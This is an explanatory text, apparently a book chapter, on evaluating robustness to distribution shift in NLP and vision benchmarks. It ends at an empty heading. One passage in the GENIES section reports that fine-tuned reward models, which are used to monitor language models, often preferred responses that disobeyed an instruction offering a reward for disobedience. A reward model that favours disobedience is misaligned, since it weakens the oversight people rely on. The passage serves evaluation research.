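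In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that earlier benchmarks often paired datasets that were too similar. To build their benchmark, BOSS, they used SimCSE, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the average list for each dataset. They then looked for test sets that differed from the training set in source and meaning, and favoured those on which a fine-tuned model did worst. The table shows the candidates for a sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews.

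| Dataset | Text | Similarity to Amazon (out of 100) | Accuracy | In BOSS as a test of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.9% | no (training data) |
| DSC | product reviews | 86 | 95.6% | no |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to mislead models | 57 | 47.4% | yes |
| Yelp | reviews from Yelp | 49 | 89.3% | no |
| IMDb | movie reviews | 37 | 92.7% | no |
| SST | sentences from movie reviews | 34 | 75.2% | yes |
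| SemEval | tweets | 25 | 49.9% | yes |

Similarity in meaning between datasets is a poor guide to how much accuracy drops. IMDb is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, but the model was almost twice as accurate on IMDb. One reason is that IMDb and DSC have no neutral class, which makes them easier. Like Wild-Time and TableShift, BOSS selects for large drops.

Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, amount of data and number of trainable parameters to see how in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are related. In sentiment analysis and named entity recognition, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores. In question answering, they rose slowly at first and then faster, perhaps because models learn shortcuts before they learn the task.

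On natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), OOD scores first fell and then rose as ID scores increased. In the example that BOSS highlights, OOD scores stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On comments that the BOSS team had altered with typos and distracting sentences, OOD scores fell steadily as ID scores rose. GLUE-X also found a roughly linear relation between ID and OOD scores on most tasks, and an inverse one on one of its two paraphrase tasks.

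### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A large language model can do a task without fine-tuning if its prompt contains instructions and a few worked examples. BOSS compares large models prompted this way with smaller models fine-tuned on the whole training dataset. The prompted model in the table is text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and the examples in its prompt come from the training dataset. Each OOD score is an average over the task's three test datasets.

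| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, ID | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuned models did better on familiar data, and the prompted model did better on shifted data in four of the five tasks. But the comparison is biased towards the prompted model, because BOSS selected test sets on which fine-tuned models did badly. ImageNet-A is similarly biased against ResNet-50.

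Calderon and colleagues did not choose tasks because models fail on them, and their results are more even. Each domain in their seven tasks has enough labels for a test-to-test comparison. GPT-4, prompted with four examples from another domain, beat the best fine-tuned model on new domains in three of the seven tasks, though one of those wins was by less than a point. Its average drop was smaller on most tasks. This is unsurprising because four examples change a model's behaviour much less than fine-tuning on thousands.

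They also found that the usual drop reflects the difficulty of the new domain more than the shift. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty between domains accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the drop on five of the seven tasks.

### When two datasets disagree about the label

When a model is applied to another team's dataset, the labelling rules change too. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* compares four datasets, named after their first authors. Waseem covers racism and sexism, Basile covers hatred of women and immigrants, and Founta and Davidson include hate of any type. A tweet that attacks gay people could therefore be labelled hate speech in Founta but not in Waseem, which is an example of concept shift. A model trained on Waseem would misclassify that tweet in Founta even if it had learned Waseem's rules perfectly.

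*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that most hate speech datasets define their individual labels but do not state which overall concept and definition they adopt. As a result, readers often can't check whether two datasets differ in these respects.

BOSS also has to treat similar labels as equal. Its models train on comments marked as toxic and are tested on tweets marked as hateful, but a rude comment that attacks no group may be toxic without being hateful. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a three-star review, which often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet in SemEval may just state a fact. Some of the 41-point drop from Amazon to SemEval may come from this difference.

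Training a second model on the test dataset doesn't show whether a drop comes from different language or different labelling rules, because that model learns both. Human scores can help if people work under the same conditions as the model. The GLUE-X annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset before they labelled the new examples. Their scores fell by seven points, which gives a rough idea of the combined effect of harder texts and changed rules. ELECTRA-large's score fell by about twice as much. The SQuAD test sets avoid most of the problem by using one labelling procedure for every source.

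### Whether unfamiliar questions reveal shortcuts

Researchers often use a test set from a different distribution to find out whether a model relies on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for models trained on SQuAD. For each of five shortcuts documented in earlier studies, such as picking an answer close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't. A model relies on the shortcut if its accuracy is much lower on the second group.

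They ranked the models by how little each relied on shortcuts and compared that ranking with the models' ranking by score on each dataset. An agreement of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows how much accuracy a model trained on each dataset loses, on average, when the shortcuts don't work.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
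|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions revealed less about shortcuts than ordinary SQuAD scores did. One explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts, so a shortcut learned on one can still raise a model's score on another. This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on the same shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing them.

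The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because the shortcut measure and the SQuAD score come from the same validation questions. Štefánik and colleagues also tested only known shortcuts, and testing on SearchQA may reveal other weaknesses. Still, a high score on an unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence that a model has avoided a particular shortcut, unless somebody has checked that the shortcut fails on that dataset.

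### GENIES and the choice of hard cases

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tests *reward models* on shifts designed to expose particular failures. Reward models predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers use them to train and monitor language models, including on tasks where people can't easily check the answers.

"Generalization Analogies" introduced 69 distribution shifts. In some, the training and test data covered very different subjects, and the models often handled these well. After fine-tuning on Python programming, LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Other shifts tested whether a model had learned to recognize responses that follow instructions, or only features that such responses usually have. In one, the better response was always the shorter one in training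 and the longer one in the test. In another, the instruction mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it, and the fine-tuned model often preferred the disobedient response.

The benchmark keeps 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. Its main score is

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the test data after training on the source data, $Z$ is the accuracy of always choosing the response that the pretrained model finds more probable, and $T$ is the accuracy that training on the target task can reach. Standard fine-tuning scored 4%, and the best method, which uses a direction in the network's internal activity to tell good responses from bad ones, scored 12%. The estimated ceiling was 48%. Even the best method was close to guessing or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

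Across all 69 shifts, the fine-tuned model agreed with the "more probable response" rule on 70% of test examples but was right on 66%. Pretraining therefore seems to have shaped the model's judgments at least as much as the fine-tuning data did. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on those designed to expose failures.

### What is out of distribution for a language model?

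A Reddit post is clearly new to a model trained only on SQuAD, but a current language model may have trained on most of the public web, including Reddit and the test questions themselves. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which BOSS datasets are OOD for the models they prompted, and that they can be sure of a shift only when the test data is newer than the training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are OOD.

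Broad training data also don't cover everything that can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. It therefore counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution. A likely example comes from BOSS, where T5-3B scored zero at finding names in all four datasets when prompted, but 35 to 57 after fine-tuning. The prompted model had probably failed to give answers in the required format.

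The most common solution is to use texts from after the training cutoff, but cutoffs are often unclear, and a newer text may be a reworded version of one in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo, an open language model, for items that match test questions in content but not in wording. They found such matches for 76% of the test questions in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, both programming benchmarks.

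Keeping a test set private prevents models from training on the exact test items, but the test could still overstate a model's general ability if its style is familiar from training. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded versions of some benchmark questions, accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points when the share of reworded questions was realistic. The gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks.

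A third option is to use new tasks. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,912 reasoning questions, newly generated to avoid leaked answers. But a task that looks new can require little new ability. In GENIES, LLaMA-30B fine-tuned on ordinary Python reached 96% of its estimated capability on a version of Python with altered rules.

Researchers can be certain that test data are new to a model if they control its whole training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of computer-written stories that should contain no typos, and then adds typos to the test stories. The shift is clear and adjustable, but the result applies to a toy model, and web training data already contain many typos.

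## Comparisons of many models across real and synthetic shifts

Most of the studies described so far compare a few training methods on one benchmark. Researchers can also take hundreds of existing models, whatever their design, and look for patterns in how they respond to a shift. The method has three steps:

1. Collect many models that learned the same task from the same training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and on an OOD test set.
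3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

Most points lie below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal if the shift did no harm, and they often fall close to a single line. Researchers usually transform both axes before fitting the line, for example with the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an accuracy $p$. This spreads out differences near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

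### Effective robustness

A model can do well on shifted data simply because it is better at the task in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

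Here $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line through ordinary models gives for an ID accuracy of $x$.

Suppose ordinary models with ID accuracies of 80% and 90% reach 72% and 82% on shifted data. Model A scores 80% on ID data and 75% on shifted data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its effective robustness is 76 − 82 = −6 points, while A's is 75 − 72 = +3.

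An ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 both score about 76% on ImageNet. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.8 and +2.1 points, respectively, so the ResNet-152 is about three points more accurate on that dataset.

A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can do this. If an ordinary model with scores of 90% and 82% on yes-or-no questions guesses at random on half of them, its scores fall to 70% and 66%. The line predicts 64% for a model with 70%, so random guessing has added two points of effective robustness.

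Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in OOD accuracy from modifying a model. The two measures can have opposite signs. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of video frames, the researchers scored each model on the worst of several similar neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary network.

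### Transfer from ImageNet-C to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions are *synthetic* shifts, made by altering existing images, and many of these come from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a standard test of everyday image damage rather than worst-case attacks, and described it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet photos, at five severities. It has three kinds of noise and four of blur but, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out, no rotated, displaced or partly hidden objects.

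The seven natural shifts, which use unaltered images, are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two tests from each of two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. If synthetic tests could stand in for natural ones, models that resist corruptions would also have high effective robustness on these shifts. The table shows the correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on the natural shifts, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), with negative values where one goes up as the other goes down.

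| Natural test set | Robustness to corruptions | Robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural shifts. This conclusion fits the two sets of photographs better than the video frames, where the correlation with corruptions is moderate.

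A weak correlation was likely on ImageNetV2 because nearly all the models have an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points there, and the margin of error on a single accuracy is up to one point, which leaves little real variation to predict. The small size of these values is better evidence than the correlation. Training a ResNet-50 on images altered by AugMix and DeepAugment (which distorts a picture by altering the internal computations of a network that redraws it) raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

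Performance on a single corruption can also be a poor guide to robustness on real shifts. Accuracy on artificially brightened images had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest of any corruption. But a ResNet-50 trained on such images had an effective robustness of −0.3 points, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only change that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help every model. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. The benefit doesn't seem to come from quantity alone. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the dataset, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, before CLIP and similar models showed much larger gains.

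### Where synthetic training images help

The YTBB-Robust results include several clear successes for synthetic training. Each row below is a ResNet-50 trained on damaged images, and all figures are in points.

| Damage in the training images | Effective robustness on YTBB-Robust | Relative robustness on YTBB-Robust | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5.4 | 6.3 | −0.2 |
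| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Greyscale | 6.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

All five networks did better on the video frames than the same network with ordinary training, possibly because online video itself often has compression damage and motion blur. On ImageNetV2 they would all have done worse than the ordinary network, because their ImageNet accuracy was 2.5 to 13 points lower and their effective robustness didn't make up for it.

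Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photos with real blur from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". Methods that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial blur also tended to help with these photos. Training on artificial images also helped on ImageNet-R, where Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

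Synthetic training seems to help when the alteration resembles the real change. For example, changing the colours of training images raised accuracy on Camelyon17, where stains differ between hospitals. However, an alteration can share a name with the real change and still be too different from it to help, as the synthetic fog in Foggy Cityscapes was from real fog.

### Realism of the task, the data and the split

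"Synthetic" and "natural" are rough labels, since PACS consists of unaltered images but poses a problem unlikely to arise in practice. Koh and colleagues suggest judging a benchmark's task, data and split separately. The task is realistic if somebody needs it done and the score reflects how well a model would meet that need. The data are realistic if they resemble what people would collect for that task. The split is realistic if the training and test sets differ in a way that could occur in real use. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it on night photos is an unrealistic split, because a sensible developer would include night photos in training.

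| | Task | Data | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | finding tumor tissue, a real need | real tissue slides | a new hospital, as in practice |
| PACS | naming seven kinds of object, with no clear use | real photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | no sketches in training, though they are easy to collect |
| Waterbirds | telling waterbirds from landbirds, with no clear use | birds pasted onto other scenes | proportions that the builders chose |
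| ImageNet-C | naming 1,000 kinds of object | real photos with computed damage | clean photos in training, one kind of damage at a time in the test |

ImageNet-C trades some realism in its data and split for control. As with Foggy Cityscapes, every altered photo has an unaltered original, so any loss of accuracy comes from the alteration. How much realism is lost depends on the corruption. JPEG compression is a computation in real life too, so the artificial version is almost identical to the real one, while artificial snow is only a pattern laid over a photo of a scene without snow.

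Testing a method only on synthetic shifts can make it look better than it is. Yu and colleagues collected 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets for ODP-Bench, a benchmark of methods that predict a model's accuracy without labels. They note that earlier papers had mostly tested these methods on synthetic corruptions, where the methods work best.

### Accuracy on the line

The line is surprising because older theory only limits how far OOD accuracy can be from ID accuracy, and models could scatter freely within that limit. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks, to find out how often the accuracies fall on a line instead, a pattern they called *accuracy on the line*. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, after stretching the axes.

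| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, to new cameras (pretrained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, to new cameras (no pretraining) | 63 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photos with Gaussian noise | – | 0.44 |
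| Camelyon17, to a new hospital | – | no clear line |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Where such a line holds, someone choosing between models can pick the one with the highest ID accuracy. A new method said to add robustness should land above the line, since moving up the line only shows that the model is better in general.

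On FMoW, models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they fell on a different one. Miller, Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety of viewpoints in ImageNet photos could help with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

Among the WILDS datasets, Camelyon17 is the clearest case where ID accuracy fails to predict OOD accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so the test set has fewer independent examples than patches. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of a few images increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than filling the training set with them did.

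Miller, Taori and colleagues also show mathematically how a line can arise. In their model, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$ and pushes the centres along a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}),$$

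where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function), which stretches the axes much as the logit does. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, ID accuracies of 80% and 90% become 72% and 82%, as in the invented example above. The approximation improves as $d$ grows, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions hardly ever lines up with the one the classifier uses.

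The model also predicts that the linear trend should fail when noise changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. To check this, Miller, Taori and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The trend should also fail when the data shift along a direction that the classifiers depend on, such as a shortcut that stops working.

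In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are not always linearly related, so the relationship needs to be checked on each new dataset. WhyShift found $R^2$ values as low as 0.04 for shifts between places in tabular data, and BOSS found OOD scores that fell as ID scores rose.

### The argument that most benchmarks are misspecified

If shortcuts are as harmful as the cow on the beach suggests, it's odd that better ID accuracy so reliably brings better OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, put the blame on the benchmarks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

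1. A harmful spurious correlation raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy.
2. If the shift in a benchmark makes such correlations harmful, models that rely on them more will do better in distribution and worse out of distribution.
3. Across many models, such a benchmark should therefore not show a strong line that slopes upwards.
4. Most popular benchmarks do show one.
5. Most popular benchmarks therefore don't test whether a model avoids harmful correlations, and ERM's good results on them are no evidence that it does.

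The second step depends on how much the correlation changes. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives the condition that it must reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough compared with the noise. Colored MNIST shows why a small change is not enough. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Here are two possible test sets:

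| | ID accuracy | Test set where colour is right 80% of the time | Test set where colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model that uses only colour | 85% | 80% | 10% |

On the first test set, the colour model loses five points but still scores highest, so using the shortcut improves a model's ranking on the benchmark. A model that relies on colour loses its lead only when colour predicts the correct label less than 75% of the time.

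Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that few meet the condition. The version of Colored MNIST with a reversed test domain meets it by design. So does Waterbirds, where the background stops predicting the type of bird in the test set. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also found spurious correlations in CivilComments. By the same criterion, the strong lines on ImageNetV2 and FMoW rule them out as tests of harmful shortcuts. Camelyon17 has no such line, so it isn't ruled out, but that doesn't prove it qualifies. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the line slope downwards.

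The third step of the argument is weaker than the others because a line also depends on which models someone plots. If the models all rely on a shortcut to about the same degree and differ mainly in general skill, their two accuracies could rise together even though the shortcut hurts them all.

Many researchers take the lines as evidence that harmful correlations are rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this using OODSelect, a method that finds parts of these test sets where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. But the researchers' reading is reasonable as a claim about averages. If most correlations in field data weaken without reversing, a model gains by using them, and an ecologist who picks the most accurate model is choosing well.

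"Misspecified" also seems too strong for WILDS. Koh and colleagues chose its datasets because the shifts occur in practice and lower accuracy, and did not require the shifts to hurt models that rely on a particular shortcut. The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW is a flaw if the dataset is used to test whether a new method ignores misleading features, but not if it is used to measure how well satellite-image models perform over time.

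Average accuracy is also a poor guide when the failures that matter are rare. HAI describes a collection of lung scans in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss patients who still need treatment.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend preferring benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation in the data. They also warn that averaging over datasets can hide differences between them. DomainBed's main average combines Colored MNIST with PACS and Office-Home. Following the first recommendation gives a better test of methods, but datasets chosen this way, like those in Wild-Time, can't show how often the problem occurs.

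### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (2021) offers another explanation for why methods succeed on some datasets and fail on others, based on two kinds of shift. In a *diversity shift*, the test data have features that never occurred in training, such as the background at a new camera. In a *correlation shift*, the relation between familiar features and the label changes, as when red digits switch from mostly high to mostly low. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both a feature and the label.

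*OoD-Bench* estimates how much of each kind of shift a dataset contains, including datasets such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, where the mix was not known in advance. Most datasets have mainly one kind, and most of the algorithms tested did not do equally well on the two groups. A method that wins on PACS-like data may therefore help little on Colored MNIST, and a single ranking over both groups will mostly reflect how many datasets of each kind it includes.

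The distinction also helps explain the lines. The misspecification argument requires a strong correlation shift, which a benchmark made up mostly of unfamiliar backgrounds or styles doesn't provide. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly argues that methods using group or domain labels suit data like Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed weaken the conditions these methods need.

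Even for a correlation shift, the result depends on the amount of training data. In one of that paper's experiments on Colored MNIST, ERM with 500 training examples reached 69% OOD accuracy, compared with 82% for a reference model given only grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90% and 93%.

The choice of training domains also affects performance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a domain to Colored MNIST. When colour in the added domain correlated with the label in the usual direction, ordinary methods still did far worse on the domain where that correlation is reversed than on the others. When the added domain had the reversed correlation, most of that difference disappeared, because the training data included an example of the reversal.

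## What domain labels and dataset selection leave out

Plots of many models show one accuracy per model for a whole test set, whose examples are selected using metadata. Metadata record where or when an example was made, but usually not what makes it look different. In Camelyon17, the hospital label combines differences in stain, scanner and patients. Studies cited by Koh and colleagues suggest that stain is the main difference, and that methods designed for stain can close the performance gap on a similar dataset made from the same slides. If so, the benchmark mostly tests robustness to changes in colour, and a method that does well on it could still fail at a hospital whose patients are older or have other types of cancer.

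GlobalWheat's metadata give the place, date and sensor of each session, but the causes of its drops are still hard to separate. Tractor-mounted cameras, which none of the European training sessions used, don't explain the drops by themselves. We can see this by comparing the Europe-trained model with a mixed model that also trained on photos from the test sessions. The gap between them was 20 to 24 points in the four Kansas sessions but only one point in the Canadian session, although all five used a tractor. In the Queensland sessions, the average gap was 8 points with a tractor and 13 with a handheld camera, even though most training sessions used handheld cameras. But all the Queensland tractor sessions date from 2015 and all the handheld ones from 2020, so the effect of the sensor can't be separated from that of the year.

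Dates can also be imprecise. MIMIC-IV, the source of the hospital tasks in Yao and colleagues' Wild-Time, shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy and gives the true period only as a three-year block. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) uses these blocks to compare intensive-care stays from 2008–2010 and 2020–2022. Average heart rate differed clearly between the periods (p = 5 × 10⁻⁸), and average breathing rate differed only slightly (p = 0.038). The paper calls this concept drift, but it compares only inputs, so it can't show whether the same heart rate predicts different outcomes in the two periods.

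A date label can also hide the cause of a drop in a model's performance. Koh and colleagues cite a case in which a switch to a new electronic records system caused such a drop. If a switch like this happens midway through a three-year block, its effect looks like a general effect of time.

### Differences inside a domain

A score for a whole domain hides any differences within it. iWildCam treats each camera as one domain, whether it took one photo or 8,494. One of GlobalWheat's "sessions" combines photos taken at various Japanese farms between 2016 and 2019.

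RxRx1's domain labels identify the experimental batch, but not which of four types of human cell the batch uses. Models do best on the most common type, which is used in half of the test batches but only a quarter of the validation batches. Koh and colleagues give this difference as the reason ERM scores 29.9% on the test set but only 19.4% on the validation set. That 10.5-point gap is about as large as the 9.9-point drop reported for the shift between batches.

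In medicine, a model may fail on a group of patients that the domain labels don't identify. A cancer subtype that is rare at one hospital may be common at another, and a model's average performance over all of a hospital's patches can't show whether it fails on that subtype. Koh and colleagues also cite evidence that the choice of scanner or technician can affect models within a single hospital.

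### OODSelect

Accuracy on the line is also a pattern in averages, and Salaudeen and colleagues use OODSelect to find parts of a test set where it reverses. The method has five steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record which models get each OOD example right.
3. Choose a subset size $S$.
4. Search for about $S$ examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.
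5. Measure the correlation again on models that were not part of the search.

For the search, each example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\, a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ are the models' accuracies in distribution and on the weighted examples, after a probit transformation. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to $S$.

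In an invented example, three models classify 80 daylight photos and 20 infrared photos from a new camera:

| | ID accuracy | Daylight photos | Infrared photos | All 100 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Model C | 90% | 80% | 30% | 70% |

Model C looks best on the new camera but is the worst on infrared photos. In TerraIncognita, the photos OODSelect picked included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those it left out included centred bobcats in daylight.

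Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset that meets this condition in each test set. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
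| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (LabelMe photos) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita (one camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

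Only the X-ray subset is larger than half of its test set. The X-ray models were trained on four other collections to predict whether an image shows any abnormality.

The two Camelyon17 hospitals each have more patches than the official test and validation hospitals, so they must be two of the three that WILDS uses for training. This may be why they show a strong overall correlation, although Miller, Taori and colleagues found no clear line on Camelyon17.

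The subset sizes are also easy to misread. Examples on which the models don't differ don't affect the correlation, so a search can add them to make a subset larger. Suppose all three models in the invented example get the same 48 daylight photos right. Adding these to the 20 infrared photos makes a subset of 68, on which the models score 85%, 82% and 79%. The reversal now covers 68% of the test set, but it still comes from the 20 infrared photos. Likewise, the 77% for X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

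### What the subsets contain

The X-rays come with medical records, so Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the subset with the full test set. The share without any finding was almost the same (39% and 38%). The share with "pleural other", a category for conditions of the lining around the lungs, was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. These percentages can hardly be shares of all X-rays, because nearly every abnormal X-ray would then have this condition. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly between the two sets.

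The paper concludes that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but the comparison shows only that such patients are more common in the subset. A more direct test would be to plot the models' accuracy on those patients alone.

The photo collections have no such records, so Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what sets the selected images apart. The descriptions for TerraIncognita, such as frost, motion blur and glare, are plausible. Those for PACS include "extreme weather conditions", which makes little sense for sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the results were inconsistent.

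### Whether chance could explain them

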